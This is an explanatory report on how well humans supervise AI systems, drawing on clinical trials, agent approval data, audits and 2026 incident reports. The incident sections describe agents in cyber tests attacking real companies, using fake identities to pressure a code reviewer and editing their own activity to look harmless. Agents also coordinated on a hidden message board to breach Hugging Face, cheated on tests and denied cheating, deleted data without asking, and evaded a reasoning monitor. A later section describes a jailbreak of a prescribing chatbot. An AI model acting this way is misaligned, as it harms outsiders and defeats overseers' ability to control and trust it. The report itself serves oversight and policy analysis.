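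The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women described by Sánchez, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such tasks suit supervision because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Checking many of the actions that AI agents propose, such as changing a dose or suspending a benefit, is more like checking a diagnosis.

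An AI system's explanations do not reliably make its output easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a reviewer less to inspect.

### Detection rates without the software

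In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how 19 experienced doctors performed without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done on days without the software.

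Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have come to depend on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the clinics introduced it, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload could explain both declines. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

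A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
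|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the temporary improvement among inexperienced doctors. Some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to security, because a cyberattack or outage would remove a tool that doctors had been using until that day.

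### Approvals outside the laboratory

The largest public measurements of how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become a matter of habit.

An approval rate alone does not show whether users catch harmful requests. Suppose two of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user might refuse 30 requests, including both harmful ones. A careless user who refused 30 at random would have only a 3% chance of catching each harmful request. Both would approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart would require a test with requests known to be harmful.

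Users also choose to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. According to Blockchain News's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they stepped in more often when something seemed unusual.

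In effect, these users moved from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching for trouble ("on the loop"). *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that some of this shift may come from people changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Watching for trouble may also be a better use of attention than approving every step, at least in programming, where people can often undo a bad change, but someone who supervises prescriptions or weapons may see the problem too late.

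In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. This mode lets the agent work longer without stopping for approval. Anthropic says that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. The company has a commercial interest in this result, since it also reports that teams using auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. And if people approve nearly everything, matching their performance is a low standard. The comparison may justify replacing approvals that people give out of habit, but it does not show that an agent in a hospital or a ministry would be safe without a reviewer.

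### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

If people often fail to catch errors, a rule that requires human review may protect the institution more than the public. Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on a survey of 41 policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or controversial system by saying that a person will correct it, and the agency and its supplier can avoid responsibility when that person fails.

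Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply to Green is that weak review is better than none, since even a reviewer who catches one error in five prevents some harm. This holds if the agency would otherwise run the same system with no reviewer. But if it would otherwise have left the decisions to caseworkers, the promise of review may have led it to adopt a system that does more harm than the caseworkers did.

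A second reply is that oversight can improve. The legal scholar Johann Laux argued in 2023 that institutions should plan for unreliable supervisors, for example by having several people decide together and requiring them to give reasons. Physicians also scored better with the traffic-light display, which suggests that poor supervision is partly a design problem. Green's proposal is compatible with this reply, since it would require evidence of this kind, though an agency would need that evidence for its own system and staff.

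Human reviewers also do more than catch errors. For example, a caseworker can make an exception when a claimant describes a circumstance the form doesn't cover. This is a good reason to keep people available for appeals, but it does not support relying on them to stop bad decisions as fast as an AI agent can make them.

### What a reviewer needs

The time reviewers need depends on what they are checking. Seven seconds is enough to compare the shape of a tail with a guide, but not to find out where the intelligence behind a proposed target came from. An institution can estimate the time needed by having staff check a sample of cases thoroughly, then limit requests to the number staff can handle at that pace.

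Reviewers also need information that does not come from the agent, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Access to other sources is not enough, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had their usual references and still did worse with flawed advice. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first makes them more likely to use those sources.

A reviewer who finds an error must also be free to act on it. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can require military staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior decision-makers. Less formal pressure can have the same effect. If a benefits office sets daily targets assuming that staff will approve almost everything, caseworkers fall behind with each refusal.

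Feedback is harder to arrange because a caseworker who approves a wrongful suspension may never hear about it, whereas participants in the aircraft experiments learned at once whether their practice answers were right. Institutions can supply some feedback by hiding known errors among real cases, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This would also let an institution measure how often its own supervisors catch errors, instead of relying on rates measured in radiologists or cadets.

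Most of the trials tested errors like those a system might make by accident. The researchers chose some of these errors deliberately, but did not adapt them to get past a particular reviewer. An attacker could choose a wrong dose that looks normal, or tamper with the records a reviewer would use to check it. The trials therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch a targeted attack. The hidden test cases should include some written by security testers who know what the reviewers look for.

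## Incident reports of AI agents exceeding their authority

An agent can exceed its authority even when no outsider has hijacked it. Between July and September 2026, a government testing body and four AI companies disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. The testers had told the agents to hack simulated targets, and nobody had told them to attack anyone real.

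### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, staff gave agents a hacking challenge inside a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It had also given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

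In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's code reviewer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer rejected the change. AISI found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

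On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages do not reliably indicate how often either model would do this again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind.

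AISI attributes the behavior to the agent's persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) described incidents that the company had found by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the search had missed. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. The testing company Irregular had built all the tests involved.

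Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic has examined the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, less closely. By the time of the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it described, and neither had noticed anything.

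In July, Anthropic judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had reason to think everything they encountered was simulated. It changed its view in September and now attributes the models' conduct to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, meaning they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

The new judgement rests mainly on tests in which researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.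 Stating explicitly what is off limits may therefore help more with some models than with others.

The misconfiguration let the models reach real companies, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. The models' biased reasoning then led them to attack what they found there. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

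Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught them reliably. Another type of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of the hacking ability of an internal research model, which had fewer safeguards than the company's released products. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet, but agents that were stuck on difficult tasks exploited weaknesses in the company's infrastructure to get online. They searched for answers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

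The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they had read that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the later intrusions gained them nothing.

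The agents, which no attacker had compromised, were supposed to work separately, but they set up a message board and divided up the work. Some began working on what would help the group instead of their own tasks. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code there until a third gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. A security response began the next day, but its leaders did not know about the message board. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents.

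### Meta and Google

On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this case, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. Meta said that Irregular had made the error (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Less is public about these cases than about the others, though Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

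Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they are weak evidence of how often test environments in general are misconfigured. But they suggest that models from different developers may attack real systems that they can reach. One supplier's mistake can also affect several customers, and public agencies often share suppliers too.

### Rates of destructive actions and cheating

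These incident reports do not show how often agents exceed their authority in everyday work. Anthropic's few incidents among 141,006 runs are not comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because every AISI agent had internet access and most of Anthropic's probably did not.

Developers have measured more ordinary kinds of overreach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether a model could finish a task without overwriting user changes that testers had deliberately put in its way. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88. If the score is the share of tasks without an overwrite, Sol destroyed data in about 17% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in about 12%. The change in training may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions and wanted Sol to manage without them. Both models scored 0.44 on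 finishing the task correctly without overwriting anything.

In a second measurement, closer to normal use, OpenAI simulated how Sol would have continued coding sessions by OpenAI staff and counted actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. The highest rate for any category was 0.251%, or about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, identifies that category as circumventing restrictions, so the figure does not measure how often Sol destroyed data.

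OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use also found a case of destruction. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol could not find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

AISI and Gray Swan have each compared models on cheating, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to achieve a task's goal. AISI's July 2026 study used hacking tests, and the table gives rates from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The December figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 scenarios.

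| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| AISI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

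The two tests used different tasks, so the table cannot show whether cheating has declined. In Gray Swan's test, the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and two models from Google were nearly 55 percentage points apart. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, offers models from Google, OpenAI and the maker of Grok. How often agents on the platform overreach could therefore depend heavily on which versions the department selects.

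Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Sol could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and tasks that take more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. In AISI's study, models often failed to admit cheating when questioned afterwards, so asking an agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check.

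### One task in 400 at government scale

OpenAI describes its rates of serious overreach as low, and they may be low for a single programmer. At a rate of one in 400 tasks, a programmer who gives an agent ten tasks a day would see it circumvent a restriction about once every eight working weeks.

By comparison, staff ran agents on GenAI.mil in about 180,000 sessions a week in April 2026. If each session carried the same risk as one of OpenAI's coding tasks, the result would be:

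0.00251 × 180,000 ≈ 450 events a week

This figure is illustrative and probably too high for that platform. Many of its agents draft staff papers and have few restrictions to circumvent, whereas OpenAI's staff use agents for long, complicated programming jobs. But even a rate 100 times lower would produce four or five events a week, and just one could matter if it involved a logistics database.

Better models misbehave less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, but notes that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Even if the rate of incidents halves, growth in use can easily keep the total from falling.

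At this volume, people cannot look for the events by hand. AINews reports that OpenAI uses another model to review tens of millions of its own agents' runs and flag problems within 30 minutes. This may limit the damage, but an agent can delete a database in much less time.

### Loosened safeguards and ordinary use

There are good reasons not to apply AISI's figure of 10 in 122 to a clinic or a benefits office. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their tests without the full safeguards of released products, and they told the agents to hack something. A hospital that uses an agent to book appointments keeps those safeguards and doesn't ask it to hack anything. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and it knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found that the filters on one of its released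 models would have blocked its three main incidents.

The incidents are still relevant, because the missing filters were designed to stop cyberattacks and would probably not stop an agent from deleting the wrong patient's records. The persistence that AISI and OpenAI describe could also arise in office work. An agent told to close a benefit claim might find that a required document is missing and invent its contents instead of reporting that it cannot finish.

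People also remove safeguards in ordinary use, by mistake or for convenience. In July 2026, users complained that Sol had deleted their data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a cleared database and an investor who lost almost all the files on his computer after giving the agent full access. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, said such deletions were most common when users enabled full access and ran the agent without a sandbox. The company counted only a handful of cases and called them extremely rare, according to The Decoder.

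Restricting an agent's own permissions may not be enough if people act on what it writes. Bonifield (2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta gave an employee wrong technical advice, which led to staff having unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data.

These cases suggest that misconfiguration is a normal hazard, but they are milder than the test incidents. The file deletions were mistakes on the user's own machine, not deliberate attacks on outsiders. But the lack of worse public cases is only weakly reassuring. Anthropic did not notice its January incident until August, and it eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts. An agency that does not keep or search its agents' records could miss a similar event altogether.

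The test incidents also happened at organisations with unusual AI expertise, which still left connections open or missed early signs. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. Agencies with less expertise will probably make configuration errors at least as often.

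Military cyber units operate in the conditions closest to those of the tests. Army Cyber Command already runs agents on a live network and plans to loosen their guardrails, and a unit that used agents to attack an adversary would presumably have to disable the same filters that AISI did. AISI now intends to restrict in advance what its agents can access, monitor them as they work, and check that every task has a legitimate solution. A hospital or benefits office could do the same and also give its agents an explicit way to hand an impossible task back to a person.

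## Audits and security reviews of systems in use

The AI companies learned what their agents had done by searching their own records, in one case seven months late. Reviewers can also examine a system that is in use, or close to being used, before anyone reports harm. Most of the weaknesses they have found so far in military, health and government systems are ordinary ones, such as excessive access, exposed passwords and missing records.

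### A memo on the Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new network for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In 2025 the military technology company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. AI models and other applications run on NGC2. It carries data to the models and their results to soldiers, so an intruder might influence both.

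On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a technology chief in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance or need. The platform kept no log of what users did, so the Army could not have traced someone who misused classified information. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

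Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", given the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau also quotes Chiulli as describing an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

All three replies to the memo came from parties with a stake in the programme. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found" in its platform. That may be true, but the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, and the access and logging problems affected the whole system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort the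 vulnerabilities by urgency and put mitigations in place. The title of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, goes further than Garciga did, since a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing its cause.

The Army was soon running target-recognition software on the platform. At an exercise in November 2025, soldiers flew a drone over old vehicles on a firing range, and the software labelled one as a tank, which started a fire mission. In the U.S. Army's briefing transcript *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, confirmed that people still looked at the target before deciding to fire. If such a model picked a wrong target on a platform without logs, investigators would struggle to tell whether someone had tampered with its data. Chiulli's findings do not show that these models are unreliable.

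### Security as the network expands

At the same briefing, Joseph Welch, the official leading NGC2, said the Army could now approve new software for the network in days, down from nearly a year. Faster approval lets the Army patch flaws sooner but leaves less time to examine each application. By July 2026 there were more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers.

Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes the checks officials say they now use. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the network, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences during tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These checks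 suggest real progress on unverified software. The officials said less about Chiulli's other concerns, which were who can see what and whether anyone keeps a record. Code scans look for software flaws, so they would probably not reveal that a model was trained on poisoned data or that a decoy could fool it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Army Modernization*, a review of the programme's schedule and cost, in August 2026. The report gives a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 fiscal year. GAO found that the Army lacked a detailed plan for either schedule or cost. It did not assess cybersecurity, but it notes that after a test in January and February 2026, Army evaluators deferred a review of system vulnerabilities to later events.

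By the end of July, the Army had declared NGC2 ready to expand, starting with the headquarters of I Corps. It may have finished the vulnerability review by then, since it had planned for a team to simulate an attack on the whole division at an exercise in May. The results of a simulated attack would be better evidence than a list of scans, though the Army has good reason to keep them secret. A DefenseScoop reporter who spent four days at the July exercise heard from soldiers about overheating equipment and fairly frequent connection problems (*'Ready, but not done'*, 2026). Users notice such losses of availability at once, but they would be much less likely to notice an intruder reading their data.

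### An outside test of Doctronic

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security testing, attacked the public chatbot of Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions in Utah. They got it to accept false medical guidance as official. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot then tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, repeated a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment.

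Most of the changes lasted for only one conversation. However, SC Media reported that a false dose could persist in the clinical note the chatbot sends to a clinician for approval. The clinician might then approve it out of automation bias.

Mindgard told Doctronic's support team about the flaws on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January that the issue was resolved. The researchers wrote on 27 January that the flaws remained, and the company's system closed the case again on 29 January. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, later said that the company takes security research seriously and tests its own systems continually.

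Pavelle's main reply was that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. He said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah version takes medications from the patient's records, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Its fixed drug list excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. A user might persuade the chatbot to say it would triple a dose, but separate software would not issue the prescription. Utah's AI office said it had known about this type of risk before the pilot began and had designed the safeguards accordingly. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

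If the Utah system works as Pavelle describes, its design follows the advice to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit the damage with ordinary software. The OxyContin result would then have little bearing on the pilot. Someone could still mislead the system about things missing from the records, such as a new side effect that makes a renewal unsafe. Mindgard did not test this, and the physicians who review the pilot's decisions are Doctronic employees.

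Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders expected tens of thousands of Utah patients in the first year and wanted the system to write some new prescriptions, such as for antibiotics. New prescriptions cannot rely on an earlier clinician's decision, so the system would lose one of the protections Pavelle emphasised. Utah's officials can attack a demonstration version of each applicant's product. Published results from such a test of the renewal system would be better evidence about its security than either company's statements.

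### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an internal watchdog, examined two chat tools that staff may use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in information and instructions, and the tool drafts a note or summary for the clinician to check, so neither tool is an agent. The review is still relevant to less supervised systems because it shows whether a large health service can detect an AI system's mistakes.

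VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found no mention of AI in a search of VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The system had no category for AI-related errors. Staff also could not identify which records a chat tool had helped write, so they could not check them.

The empty search is poor evidence that the tools are safe. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a 1.5% rate of invented content, 44% of which could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. VA could not measure how many staff used the tools for clinical work, but one internal discussion site about them had 10,997 active users in 90 days. With use on that scale, some errors have very probably reached patients' records. A safety manager who found one might well have filed it under the resulting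 harm, such as a wrong dose, without knowing AI was involved.

VA had applied stricter rules to a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It rated the product "high-impact", a federal label for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. AI with this label must be tested before use, monitored and overseen by humans. VA did not give the chat tools this label, although 79 of 135 instructions that staff had shared for use with them were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. Department leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text rather than finding existing pages.

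The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, and reasoned that this was not high-impact because they checked the output and did not base decisions mainly on it. A doctor who edits an AI draft could make the same argument. The strength of that reasoning depends on how carefully people check the output.

VA OIG inspectors first warned of a patient-safety risk in January 2026, in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA then gave its patient-safety centre a role in AI oversight and began planning an AI category for safety reports. It accepted two of the three final recommendations in full and the third in principle, with a target date of April 2027 for all three. VA has also enabled web search in Copilot Chat, which gives the tool more current information but exposes it to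 text that anyone can write.

### Nine agents at a health technology company

Public accounts of agents working inside health companies are rare. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents that could run commands, query databases and send data over the internet for a company that serves hospital networks. Maiti, vice-president of trust at the health technology company Commure, helped to secure the system that the paper assesses.

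On 11 March 2026, a tenth AI agent checked the nine agents' machines and found four high-severity problems on three of them. One machine had 12 access keys in a start-up file. On two machines, any program could read the file that held all of an agent's credentials. The fourth problem was an exposed key for the service that runs the agents' language model. The company fixed all four the same day, but some medium-severity problems with stored credentials remained open. The other six machines had no problems above low severity.

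The company had tightened permissions on stored credentials in its standard machine setup on 16 February, but more than three weeks later the audit found credentials with loose permissions. Maiti calls this kind of inconsistency configuration drift. A hospital with hundreds of agents could easily have the same problem, and its staff might believe that one fix had reached every machine.

Maiti proposes four layers of protection:

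1. An isolated environment keeps a hijacked agent away from other systems on the same machine.
2. A separate program holds the access keys and makes requests for the agent, so an attacker who controls the agent cannot copy them.
3. Network rules let each agent contact only approved destinations.
4. Labels tell the model which text comes from outsiders and should not count as instructions.

Ordinary software enforces the first three. The fourth relies on the model to respect the labels, and Maiti acknowledges that it is the weakest.

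The paper is less clear about how many of the four layers were in use. Its summary describes all four as deployed, but a later passage calls the design the "current migration target", and a comparison of the successive setups places the first three layers in the future version. The agents already had written rules against following outsiders' instructions. Maiti also describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps cover 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

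The measurements cover how the machines were set up, such as whether a firewall was on and who could read a file. Maiti reports no attack success rate before or after the changes. Maiti says the design directly addresses nine of the eleven cases that Shapira and colleagues documented in their two-week study, but bases this on matching each case to a layer of the design, without testing the design against them. One of the nine is a case of agents helping each other, which Maiti lists as needing no defence.

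The auditing agent is itself a risk because it can log in to all nine machines, so an attacker who hijacked it could reach the whole group. The company records the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter, which would help investigators afterwards but would not stop an attack. Maiti suggests that a conventional scanner without a language model might do the job more safely.

### The federal inventory of AI uses

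US civilian agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total, according to Executive Gov. Agencies rated 445 of these uses, about 12%, as high-impact.

Agencies decide for themselves which uses get the high-impact label. They initially presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). Counting those would raise the share to about 15%. In April 2026, agencies had to apply the required safeguards to certain high-impact uses or stop using them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their lists around that time and some removed the high-impact label. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but removing a label also removes the obligation to apply the safeguards or stop the use. In August,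 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

The figure of 445 is therefore the number of uses that agencies acknowledge as high-impact, whether or not those uses have every required safeguard. Agencies can waive requirements, and *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells them to report information about their waivers. The headline totals include both uses that comply fully and uses that have a waiver.

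In the 2024 inventory, agencies identified 227 AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety, and 206 of them (91%) received extensions of up to a year to meet the requirements then in force, according to MeriTalk. Independent evaluation was among the requirements that agencies most often asked to postpone. A system with an extension may still have had some safeguards, but the agency had not yet met all of the requirements for it.

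The inventories have also contained mistakes. GAO audited 20 agencies' earlier lists and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, and two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. GAO notes in a separate review that the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting requirements, so it does not appear in the published totals in the same way. The largest known deployment of agents in government therefore falls partly outside the main public record of government AI.

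### What different reviewers can find

Suppose a hospital's agent has three weaknesses. Its access keys are in a file that any program can read, its chatbot accepts false medical guidance, and nobody labels the notes it writes. An outside tester like Mindgard would probably find the chatbot's weakness but might never see the other two from the public website. The company's own security staff could find the exposed keys in minutes. An inspector general would be most likely to discover the missing labels, because inspectors can interview managers and compare what different offices know.

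Outside testers can publish findings that a company would prefer to keep quiet, but they often cannot tell whether the version they attacked is the one in use. Some testers, such as Mindgard, also sell their services, which gives them a reason to choose alarming examples, although others can check the results by repeating the test.

Official auditors have better access and less to gain commercially, but the scope of their assignment limits what they find. GAO could publish a thorough audit of NGC2 without examining its cybersecurity because Congress had asked about other things. The VA inspectors studied how the department manages its chat tools but did not try to hack them or measure their error rate. Audits are also slow. The VA inspectors finished collecting evidence in early February and published in June, after at least one of the tools had changed.

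A company's report on itself can contain details that outsiders could not obtain, such as the exact file that exposed a key. But the company chooses what to measure and whether to publish. Chiulli's memo drew on the same kind of inside access but was not written for the public, which makes its criticism more credible. The public learned of it only because someone gave it to reporters.

### No common count of incidents

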